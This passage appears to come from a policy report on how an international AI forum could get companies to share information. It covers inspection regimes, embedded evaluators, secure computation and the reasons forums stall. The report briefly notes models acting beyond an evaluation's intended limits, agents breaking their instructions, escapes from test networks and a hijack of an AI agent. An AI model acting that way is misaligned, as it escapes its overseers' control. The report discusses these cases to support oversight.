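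METR lists eight reviews and tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems between March and November 2026. Even if none of them leaked a secret, that would be weak evidence of safety, because with a 31% chance of a leak per project, eight projects in a row would still finish without a leak one time in twenty. Ruling out a 3% chance with the same confidence would take about a hundred projects without a leak. However, *p* should count only the risk that sharing adds. A company whose own staff and suppliers might leak anyway loses less by admitting an evaluator than the formula suggests.

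The formula leaves out the harm that accurate information can do to a company when nothing leaks and the forum uses it as intended. If *e* is the expected harm from an embarrassing verdict or a new restriction, the condition becomes *v* + *k* > *pL* + *e*. When *e* is 3, the company in the example refuses to share even if *p* is zero, so better security cannot persuade it.

| Term | Remedies | Effect in the example |
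|---|---|---|
| Raise *v* | Report flaws to the company first; let one accepted test replace several countries' tests | At *v* = 5, it shares below 6% |
| Raise *k* | Require sharing as a condition of sale; publish the names of companies that refuse | At *k* = 8, it shares below 10% |
| Lower *p* | Fewer recipients, vetted staff, secure rooms | *p* has to fall below 3% |
| Lower *L* | Share only the result; wait until the secret is stale | At *L* = 20, it shares below 15% |
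| Lower *e* | Promise not to punish honest reports | It matters most for incidents |

The last remedy needs limits, since a blanket amnesty would protect negligent companies too.

### How older institutions keep secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare factories that make or use certain chemicals and to let inspectors in. Its confidentiality annex limits inspectors to the information they need, and staff must keep it confidential for five years after they leave. The chemical industry helped work out these rules before governments signed.

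The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules apply to challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to a site in another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present, or let inspectors enter only some buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on protecting companies' secrets comes from several thousand routine industry inspections. The US Senate added a condition that no sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.

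Those visits have led to no prominent leak of a trade secret, and the known breaches concern politics. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked near the inspectorate's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2019 internal papers from the inspectorate's inquiry into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, reached the press, and an investigation blamed two former inspectors.

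Nuclear safeguards protect secrets that are both commercial and military. Under the standard agreement, a state can insist that IAEA inspectors read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and take no copy. Between 1980 and 1983, the owners of centrifuge technology, used to enrich uranium, negotiated a further compromise with the inspectorates. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. They see enough to tell whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium, but not enough to learn how the centrifuges work.

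The most damaging theft of centrifuge designs was by a company employee, not an inspector. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took them in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor. The IAEA has also failed to protect some of its own confidential information. Its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach the press within hours, and in 2025 it concluded that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents.

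Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. It works without governments. About twenty specialists from other companies spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch its staff at work, and tell its managers what is wrong. Only the operator receives the full report, but all members receive lessons from accidents and near misses. The operators cooperate because a disaster at one plant can shut down the others.

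WANO has had no prominent leak of a review, and critics worry more that it shares too little. Until the Fukushima accident in 2011, its reviews focused on how people ran a plant and mostly ignored the plant's design. WANO then widened the scope of its reviews and began conducting them every four years instead of every six. Its American counterpart passes some reports to the US regulator. Campaigners sued to obtain them, and in 1992 an appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold commercial information that companies had given voluntarily and did not normally publish. A forum on AI would need similar protection in every member state, because a journalist could otherwise request a company's file in whichever country had the most generous disclosure law.

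American aviation uses intermediaries to collect sensitive safety information. In 1975 the regulator invited pilots to report mistakes, but pilots distrusted it because it could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually escape a penalty. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Since 2007 airlines have also given flight recordings to MITRE, a non-profit contractor, which shares the combined results with the airlines and the regulator.

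| System | What members share | Who sees it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations of chemicals; access to factories | Secretariat; other states see declarations under classification rules | Dismissal, and possible loss of immunity from prosecution; the organisation itself is not liable |
| Nuclear safeguards | Accounts of nuclear material; plant designs | IAEA staff; its board sees conclusions | Discipline; a state can also refuse an inspector |
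| WANO | Full access to a plant during a review | The operator and the review team | Loss of the trust that opens plants |
| Pooled flight data | Recordings and staff reports | MITRE; others see combined results | Airlines can stop contributing |

Pooling data does not ensure that anyone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, investigators found that the regulator's data already showed more than 15,000 close encounters over roughly the previous three years. Pooling also conceals which company a report came from only if enough companies take part. An incident report from one of forty airlines is fairly anonymous, but experts could often guess which of five AI companies had written one.

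### What AI companies already share

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. This was a small version of the arrangement in which one institute examines the confidential information and shares its conclusions with the others. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also promised the American institute early access, as MediaPost reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*.

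In return for sharing information with government testers, companies can learn about security flaws before criminals exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, the testers could take over the computer in about half of their attempts.

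Companies also share some information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, agreed in 2025 to exchange information on security flaws, threats and worrying new abilities. Governments see this information only if a member chooses to pass it on. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic published its finding that two OpenAI models showed "concerning behavior", particularly around misuse. The companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests but limited their risk by using only public models.

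Outside testing can cause accidents as well as leaks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended limits of an evaluation at two of its testing partners. The tests had deliberately used weaker safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work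 and banning evaluators from working for two companies at once. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can black out information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision,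 in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers, and METR has no such powers.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out many of the terms and welcomes the agreements, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Main limit |
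|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
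| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results for internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may not demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. In the model's terms, this rule separates *L*, which deserves protection, from *e*, which mostly does not. But Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The published terms provide no neutral referee for disagreements between the two. The Chemical Weapons Convention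 has a commission for such disputes, and a permanent forum could offer something similar.

Employees face risks too. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, other staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

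Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, that Anthropic pays for this work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A forum that paid evaluators from members' contributions would remove that conflict, but evaluators would still depend on companies for access.

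### The American block on British testing

A government can also stop a willing company from sharing. In late September 2026 the White House asked the main American developers to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials argued that the companies were American and that the United States should test their models first. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

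The administration reversed its decision after about two weeks. Reuters reported the reversal on 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

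For two weeks the terms *v*, *k*, *p* and *L* hardly mattered, because any company that shared information risked displeasing the White House. If that would harm a company by more than *v* + *k*, the company refuses however secure the institute is. A forum with Chinese members could expect worse treatment than the British institute, which is well funded, employs experienced testers and belongs to a close ally. A written commitment from Washington could prevent this, but only for as long as the administration that gave it stayed in office.

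### Secure rooms and encrypted tests

The oldest technical remedy is for evaluators to work at the company, on machines without an internet connection, and leave with notes that someone has checked. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre of this kind in Banbury, England, which opened in 2010. British staff with security clearance examined its source code there, supervised by a board led by the national cybersecurity agency. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the examiners could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. AI evaluators would have the same difficulty showing that the model they test is the one customers use.

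A company and an evaluator can test a model inside a protected area of a chip without showing each other the model or the test questions. The company loads its encrypted model, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip issues a signed statement of which program is running, which both sides can check before they release their keys. Only the agreed output, such as a score, leaves the protected area. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which also helps to keep the questions out of future training data.

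These methods suit fixed questions better than long investigations, in which evaluators decide what to try next after reading what the model did. They also require trusting the chip. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The company being tested usually has that access. Since American firms design most of these chips, China might also not trust the signed statement.

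Secure computation can also pool numbers that companies will not reveal. Suppose that companies A, B and C had 4, 1 and 7 serious incidents. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it when only the last two digits of the sum count. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other two companies.

| | Incidents | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
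| From A | 4 | 23 | 60 | 21 |
| From B | 1 | 50 | 17 | 34 |
| From C | 7 | 88 | 9 | 10 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 12 | 61 | 86 | 65 |

The companies publish only the bottom row of parts. Since 61 + 86 + 65 = 212, everyone learns from the last two digits that there were 12 incidents. But A can subtract its own 4 to learn that the others had 8 between them, and if there were only two companies, each could work out the other's number. The method also can't detect false numbers.

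A check on training scale can reveal even less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that the company did not declare. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is doing.

### Whether a safe forum would learn enough

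One objection to all these protections is that a forum safe enough for companies would learn too little to write good rules. If members see only scores and totals, they might regulate whatever companies find convenient to measure. Assessors who have to negotiate for access may also soften their reports. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident together, told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

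Supporters reply that inspectors need only a few verified facts to check compliance with most rules. To enforce a rule that companies must isolate models with strong hacking abilities, an inspector needs to know whether a model passed the hacking threshold, whether its test network had an outside connection and whether the company reported any escapes by the model. None of this requires access to the model weights. Similarly, the ozone treaty's secretariat publishes national totals for groups of chemicals, which conceal how much of each chemical a single factory makes.

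Reviewers can also publish a critical verdict without publishing all the evidence behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey that Anthropic cited had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion relies on evidence that readers cannot see, so that they know where they have to trust METR.

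A small sample can be enough if the inspector chooses it at random. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of its AI agents at work, and 1% show an agent breaking its instructions. An inspector who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If the company selects the 300, the inspector may find none. Even a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including an escape that appears in just one of the 10,000 transcripts.

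The reply therefore holds for routine checks but is weak for rare events, where investigators may not know what to look for. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. A forum could send a few investigators with broad access after serious incidents and show the other members only their conclusions, but it would first have to learn of the incidents. Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but a forum abroad would learn of them only if the US government shared the reports.

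## Why some permanent forums produce only talk, and what prevents it

Even if companies told a forum everything it wanted to know, its members might do nothing with the information. A talking shop is hard to recognise from outside, because it publishes agendas and closing statements like any other body. It helps to ask:

- whether the forum produces rules, data or decisions that people outside it use
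- whether its members do anything that they would not have done without it
- whether members commit resources, such as a budget, permanent staff and delegates with authority to make promises

A forum can pass one of these tests and fail another. By 1985 the seismologists preparing for a test ban had designed a network and run a worldwide trial, but no government had given up testing because of their work. Changes in conduct matter most, but they can take decades to appear and are hard to attribute to the forum. Resources are easier to check and often give an earlier warning, because governments that lose interest in a forum tend to stop funding it and start sending junior officials long before they close it.

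### Living, dead and zombie organisations

Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has tried to count the organisations that carry on without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) covers 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All had a secretariat and aimed for at least free trade among their members.

She judged each organisation year by year on its meetings and its members' trade. For trade she used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If the model predicted $100 billion of trade among the members and they traded only $90 billion, she took the gap as a sign that political barriers remained.

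| | Members trade less than predicted | Members trade as much as predicted, or more |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is active | Zombie | Alive |
| The organisation is inactive or has vanished from the yearbook of international organisations | Dead | Dead |

About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The standard for being alive was generous: one meeting a year and ordinary levels of trade were enough. Zombies could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, became a zombie after its leaders stopped meeting in 1994, but counted as alive again when its members met after the Arab Spring.

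The quality and freedom of the staff helped to explain the differences. Gray measured freedom by how much authority the common institutions had in practice, on a scale from 0, for none, to 5, where they took the main decisions. She measured quality by the city where the secretariat worked, reasoning that able people avoid jobs in difficult places. She rated each city by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its diplomats for living there, which was nothing in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. The secretariat of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) is in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when governments chose it. By 2012, after crime and poverty had grown, reviewers found that young staff stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

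Organisations with more independent staff and headquarters in more pleasant cities were more likely to be alive. The evidence on zombies is weaker than the evidence on death. In one set of estimates, the link between staff independence and zombie status was significant only at the 10% level, and in another it was indistinguishable from zero. The links may also arise because governments give little authority and a poor location to organisations they expect to fail. Gray accounted for this only roughly, by including how similarly members voted at the UN, and she doubted that states would bother to found bodies they expected to fail.

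An AI forum would probably sit in a city like Geneva or London, so its location should not deter potential staff. But it would compete for them with AI companies, which pay far more than any secretariat. It would also lack a benchmark like the gravity model of trade, because nobody can calculate how much safety testing countries would do without a forum.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later policy brief, separates two reasons why an organisation may produce little. Its staff may be unable to do what members want, or members may not want it to do anything. More money helps only in the first case.

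### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including every state with nuclear weapons, and many of them keep expert delegations there. It and its predecessors negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It has concluded no treaty since the 1996 nuclear test ban, which had to go to the UN General Assembly for adoption because India objected. Yet it still held 29 formal plenary meetings over 24 weeks of sessions in 2025, according to its annual report.

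Consensus in UN talks normally means that nobody formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain. Both work in the UN's disarmament office. A state can join a consensus and still put its reservations on record. In the Conference, however, the rule covers procedure as well as treaties, so one member can prevent talks from starting:

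1. Each January the members adopt an agenda, usually without difficulty.
2. They then need consensus on a programme of work, which sets up working bodies and says whether each may negotiate or only discuss.
3. They need consensus again on who chairs these bodies and when they meet.
4. The mandates expire at the end of the year, and the members start again.

The presidency of the Conference on Disarmament rotates among six countries each session, in alphabetical order, so each has little time to broker a deal. In 2020, three draft programmes of work failed between 13 February and 2 March.

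The veto does more damage because members link the items on the agenda. The Conference has four main subjects: nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, guarantees that nuclear powers will not attack states without nuclear weapons, and weapons in space. Western countries give priority to the ban on bomb material, Russia and its partners to space weapons, and many developing countries to disarmament and the guarantees. Each group resists work on another group's priority unless its own gets equal treatment.

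A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Each of three groups gains 5 from talks on its own subject and loses 2 from talks on each of the other two subjects.

| Talks begin on | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's subject only | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| B's subject only | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| C's subject only | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| All three subjects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two groups would veto each subject if it stood alone, but all three would accept the package, so linkage helps here, as Keohane expected. But if one state in group A would lose 8 from talks on C's subject instead of 2, the package leaves it 5 worse off overall, and it objects. If the others then drop C's subject, group C loses 4 and objects instead. One state's strong objection to one subject has stopped work on all of them. Pakistan has done roughly this over bomb material, because a ban on new production would leave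 India with the larger stock.

Members can also avoid blame, because consultations on the programme take place in private and the annual reports record a failure to agree without naming those responsible. Ebo and Prizeman point out that several states may share an objection and hide behind the one that voices it.

In a March 2022 decision, reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), the conference's members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the deadlock "not acceptable", according to UN News' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’*. In 2025, members agreed on their work within two weeks for the first time since 1996 and then had some of their most detailed discussions in decades, according to UN Geneva (2026), but these were still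 not negotiations.

The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because members agreed on the chemical weapons treaty under the same rule. The review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can adopt decisions by a two-thirds vote, after a 48-hour delay, if efforts at consensus fail, but they have never done so. The one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports. Most states think a text without the nuclear powers' support would carry little weight. Political division seems to be the deeper cause in both forums, and the Conference on Disarmament's procedures make it worse.

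### Rules that ask for little

A forum can also produce rules that its members obey but that achieve little. In the early 1990s, several scholars reported that states mostly kept their treaty commitments with little enforcement, and concluded that breaches were better treated as management problems than as cheating. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the finding but not the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway.

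An agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If ten countries already test 80% of their frontier models before release and agree on a rule requiring 80%, compliance is perfect but nothing changes. Suppose instead that ten countries test 40% and agree on a rule requiring 100%. If seven obey and three carry on as before, compliance is only 70%, but the average share of models tested rises from 40% to 82%.

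Deeper rules are also harder to keep, because a government gains more by breaking a rule that restrains it more. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore expected deep agreements to need stronger enforcement. The Montreal Protocol fits this fairly well, since it backed its cuts with the threat of trade restrictions. It also shows that a modest agreement can become deep, as its limits on CFCs tightened over time. The argument is hard to apply because judging an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it.

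### What the AI summits promised and delivered

The AI summits have no staff or budget of their own, so they fail the resources test. They mostly produce declarations, but some promises made at them led to action.

| Summit | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | An expert report on AI risks; tests of new models by governments before release | The report has appeared in several editions; testing began, but companies take part voluntarily |
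| Seoul, May 2024 | A network of safety institutes; safety frameworks from 16 companies by the next summit; proposals for common risk thresholds | The network opened in November 2024; many companies published frameworks; governments agreed no common thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest | The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement; the foundation began with $400 million in pledges |
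| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration; company promises to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages | About 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration; no international body checks the promises |

Governments kept the promises that a few of them could carry out alone. Britain could pay for a report and a testing institute without anyone's consent, and ten or so willing governments could form a network. Governments did not keep the promise that required many of them to agree on a limit. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU had promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

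The company frameworks are the best test of whether the summits changed what companies do. In Seoul, companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. By the end of 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had issued theirs before the summit, so the promise changed little for them. The other nine published later, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon doing so in the days around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. Some of them might have written one anyway, since customers and the EU were asking similar questions. The frameworks also constrain companies less than they appear to, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

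The declarations gained support as they became less demanding. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a text that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. About 60 signed in Paris, where the subject was broader. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text, endorsed the one in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatures of the four but was probably among the least demanding.

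### The Global Partnership and the Global Dialogue

Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. It had more of the features of a permanent forum than the summits did. The OECD hosted its secretariat, centres in Montreal and Paris supported its work, and experts wrote reports on responsible AI, data, the future of work and the use of AI in business. Ministers met about once a year.

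The Partnership produced reports, but its members had no duty to answer them or say whether they had acted on them. It also depended heavily on the few governments that paid for its expert centres, and it did much the same work as the OECD's own AI staff. In July 2024 members agreed to combine the two under the Partnership's name, which gave the new body 44 members. The merger addressed the problem of capacity by ending the duplication and providing steadier administration. It added no requirement for members to make decisions, since the OECD's AI principles are also voluntary, and China remained outside.

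The UN Global Dialogue reaches many more countries, including China. The General Assembly designed it as a two-day annual meeting held alongside an existing UN event, and the first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The meeting produces a summary written by its two co-chairs, not a negotiated text. The co-chairs also consult governments on "common understandings" that will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy in 2027.

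This format avoids deadlock because there is nothing to block, but that also means a government can attend every year without committing itself to anything. The Dialogue also has few resources and borrows its staff from other parts of the UN. It is too early to tell whether it has changed what governments do, but the 2027 meeting in New York will give some indication. If delegates start from the Geneva summary and report what they have done about it, the Dialogue will be building on its own work, but if they repeat the same speeches, it will be on the way to becoming a talking shop.

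### Remedies and their record

Of the possible remedies, Gray's research most directly supports an independent budget and staff. Her 2026 brief compares CARICOM with the smaller Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States. CARICOM's secretariat has no real enforcement powers, and governments often send delegates who lack the authority to make commitments, so plans go unfulfilled. The Eastern Caribbean body can draft legislation for its members and coordinate how they apply it, and most of its members share a currency. Gray considers it the liveliest organisation in the region. Its members are also fewer and more alike, so its staff are not the only reason for its success. The Conference on Disarmament has experienced UN staff, but they have not been able to make up for disagreement among its members.

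Setting a deadline worked for the nuclear test ban. In December 1995 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty that states could sign by the autumn of 1996. It adopted one on 10 September, a month after the Geneva talks ended (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026).

Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In October, 163 states called for negotiations in a UN committee. But the talks take place under a weapons convention that decides by consensus, and in November its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, which carries an Associated Press report. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, still called the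 result a "significant achievement" because experts now have a mandate to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The convention's members set a later date when time ran out, whereas the treaty's supporters in 1996 had another place to take it.

Defaults decide what happens when governments fail to agree. Tacit acceptance in shipping is one example, and the WTO has another. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling by withholding consensus. The WTO reversed this, so that a ruling now stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. That worked for more than twenty years, but appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, and this one remaining veto was enough to undermine the default. The United States blocked new judges until the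 appeal body could no longer sit, in December 2019. A losing country can now appeal to a body that has no judges, which leaves the ruling unresolved. A useful default for the Conference on Disarmament would be to continue last year's mandates until members agreed to change them. Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* reports that an informal paper from the conference's president in 2013 mentioned longer-lasting programmes of work. Mandates still run for one year.

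Majority decisions can overcome a few isolated opponents. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, although Russia abstained and has never joined. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. If the United States lost a vote on frontier AI, the outcome would be more like the nuclear case, because most leading developers are American. Ebo and Prizeman add that members tend to return to consensus once a treaty exists. The parties to the nuclear ban have made every decision at their three meetings by consensus, though their rules allow a two-thirds vote.

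Published scorecards can change what governments do, as the Financial Action Task Force's lists show, but they also create a reason to cheat. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a company. Governments rewrote laws to improve their rank, and India rose from 142nd in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. India's score was based only on Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those cities could raise the whole country's rank. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the report after investigators found that staff had altered data, including China's. An AI forum that ranked countries or companies would come under similar pressure and need to publish its data and methods so that others could check the scores.

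A duty to report has worked best where someone pays for the work. Nearly all parties to the Montreal Protocol send in their figures every year, and its fund helps finance the government offices in developing countries that collect them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since the 1980s to report annually on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but for most of that time fewer than half did so, and the rest faced no penalty. For AI, national laws would also have to require companies to report. A less demanding version, which would have suited the Global Partnership, is a duty to reply. Members could reject a recommendation but would have to say publicly, within a year, what they had done about it and why.

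### The defence of talk

Some forums that look idle later prove useful. Gray writes of "politically useful dormancy", in which an organisation keeps its legal authority, records and contacts at low cost until governments need them. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid ended, the organisation lost its main purpose, and its talks on a European free trade area failed. Members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with new work on statistics, policy reviews and development aid.

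Contacts can matter in a crisis too. In October 1948 a Soviet veto stopped the UN Security Council from acting on the blockade of Berlin. In February 1949 Stalin answered a journalist's questions about Berlin without repeating his usual demand over the city's currency, and Philip Jessup, an American diplomat at the UN, asked his Soviet counterpart, Yakov Malik, whether the omission was deliberate. A month later Malik replied that it was "not accidental". Private talks followed, and the blockade ended on 12 May 1949. Moscow already had a motive to stop, because the airlift had shown that the blockade was failing, but the conversation let each government find out quietly that the other was ready.

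The Conference on Disarmament's defenders make a similar case. Pakistan, which held the presidency at the end of the 2026 session, compared it to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, and argued that the bus is not at fault. It also said that governments would struggle to rebuild such a body if they lost it, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly*. The argument has some merit, although Pakistan has itself blocked talks on bomb material.

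Idle forums that later proved useful are easier to remember than those that did not. Gray counts the Arab Maghreb Union as revived, but its members' economies remain among the least integrated of any region. An idle forum can also block a better one. In 2005 Canada and five other countries prepared a resolution that would have moved the Conference's four main subjects to committees under the General Assembly, and offered to hand the work back if the Conference recovered. Some powerful states objected, Canada withdrew, and the plan collapsed. States that dislike a proposal can still insist that it belongs in the Conference, where they know it will stall. An AI forum could avoid this if its charter allowed members to take a subject elsewhere after, say, two years without progress.

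## Which states would have to take part

According to the UN panel, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries combined. The gap between companies is wider. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Chinese models have nevertheless trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in the same article.

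A forum without the United States would have few frontier models to test, and one without China would miss models that match American ones within a year. The ChinaTalk article argues that the United States need not wait for China before acting, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. The think tank IFP estimated that the difference in computing power alone should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover half of it through distillation, training a model on a better model's output.

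These numbers allow a rough calculation of how much a strict American law might reduce the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 13/4, or 3.25 months. If a law halved American companies' computing power, the 13-month lead would shrink to 9.75 months. The actual gap, an estimated 6.5 months, would fall to about 4.9 months if distillation still recovered half of the lead, or to 3.25 months if it still saved Chinese companies 6.5 months. The figures are shaky because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. They suggest that American lawmakers need not wait for China, but an American law would not make Chinese companies seal their own test environments any better.

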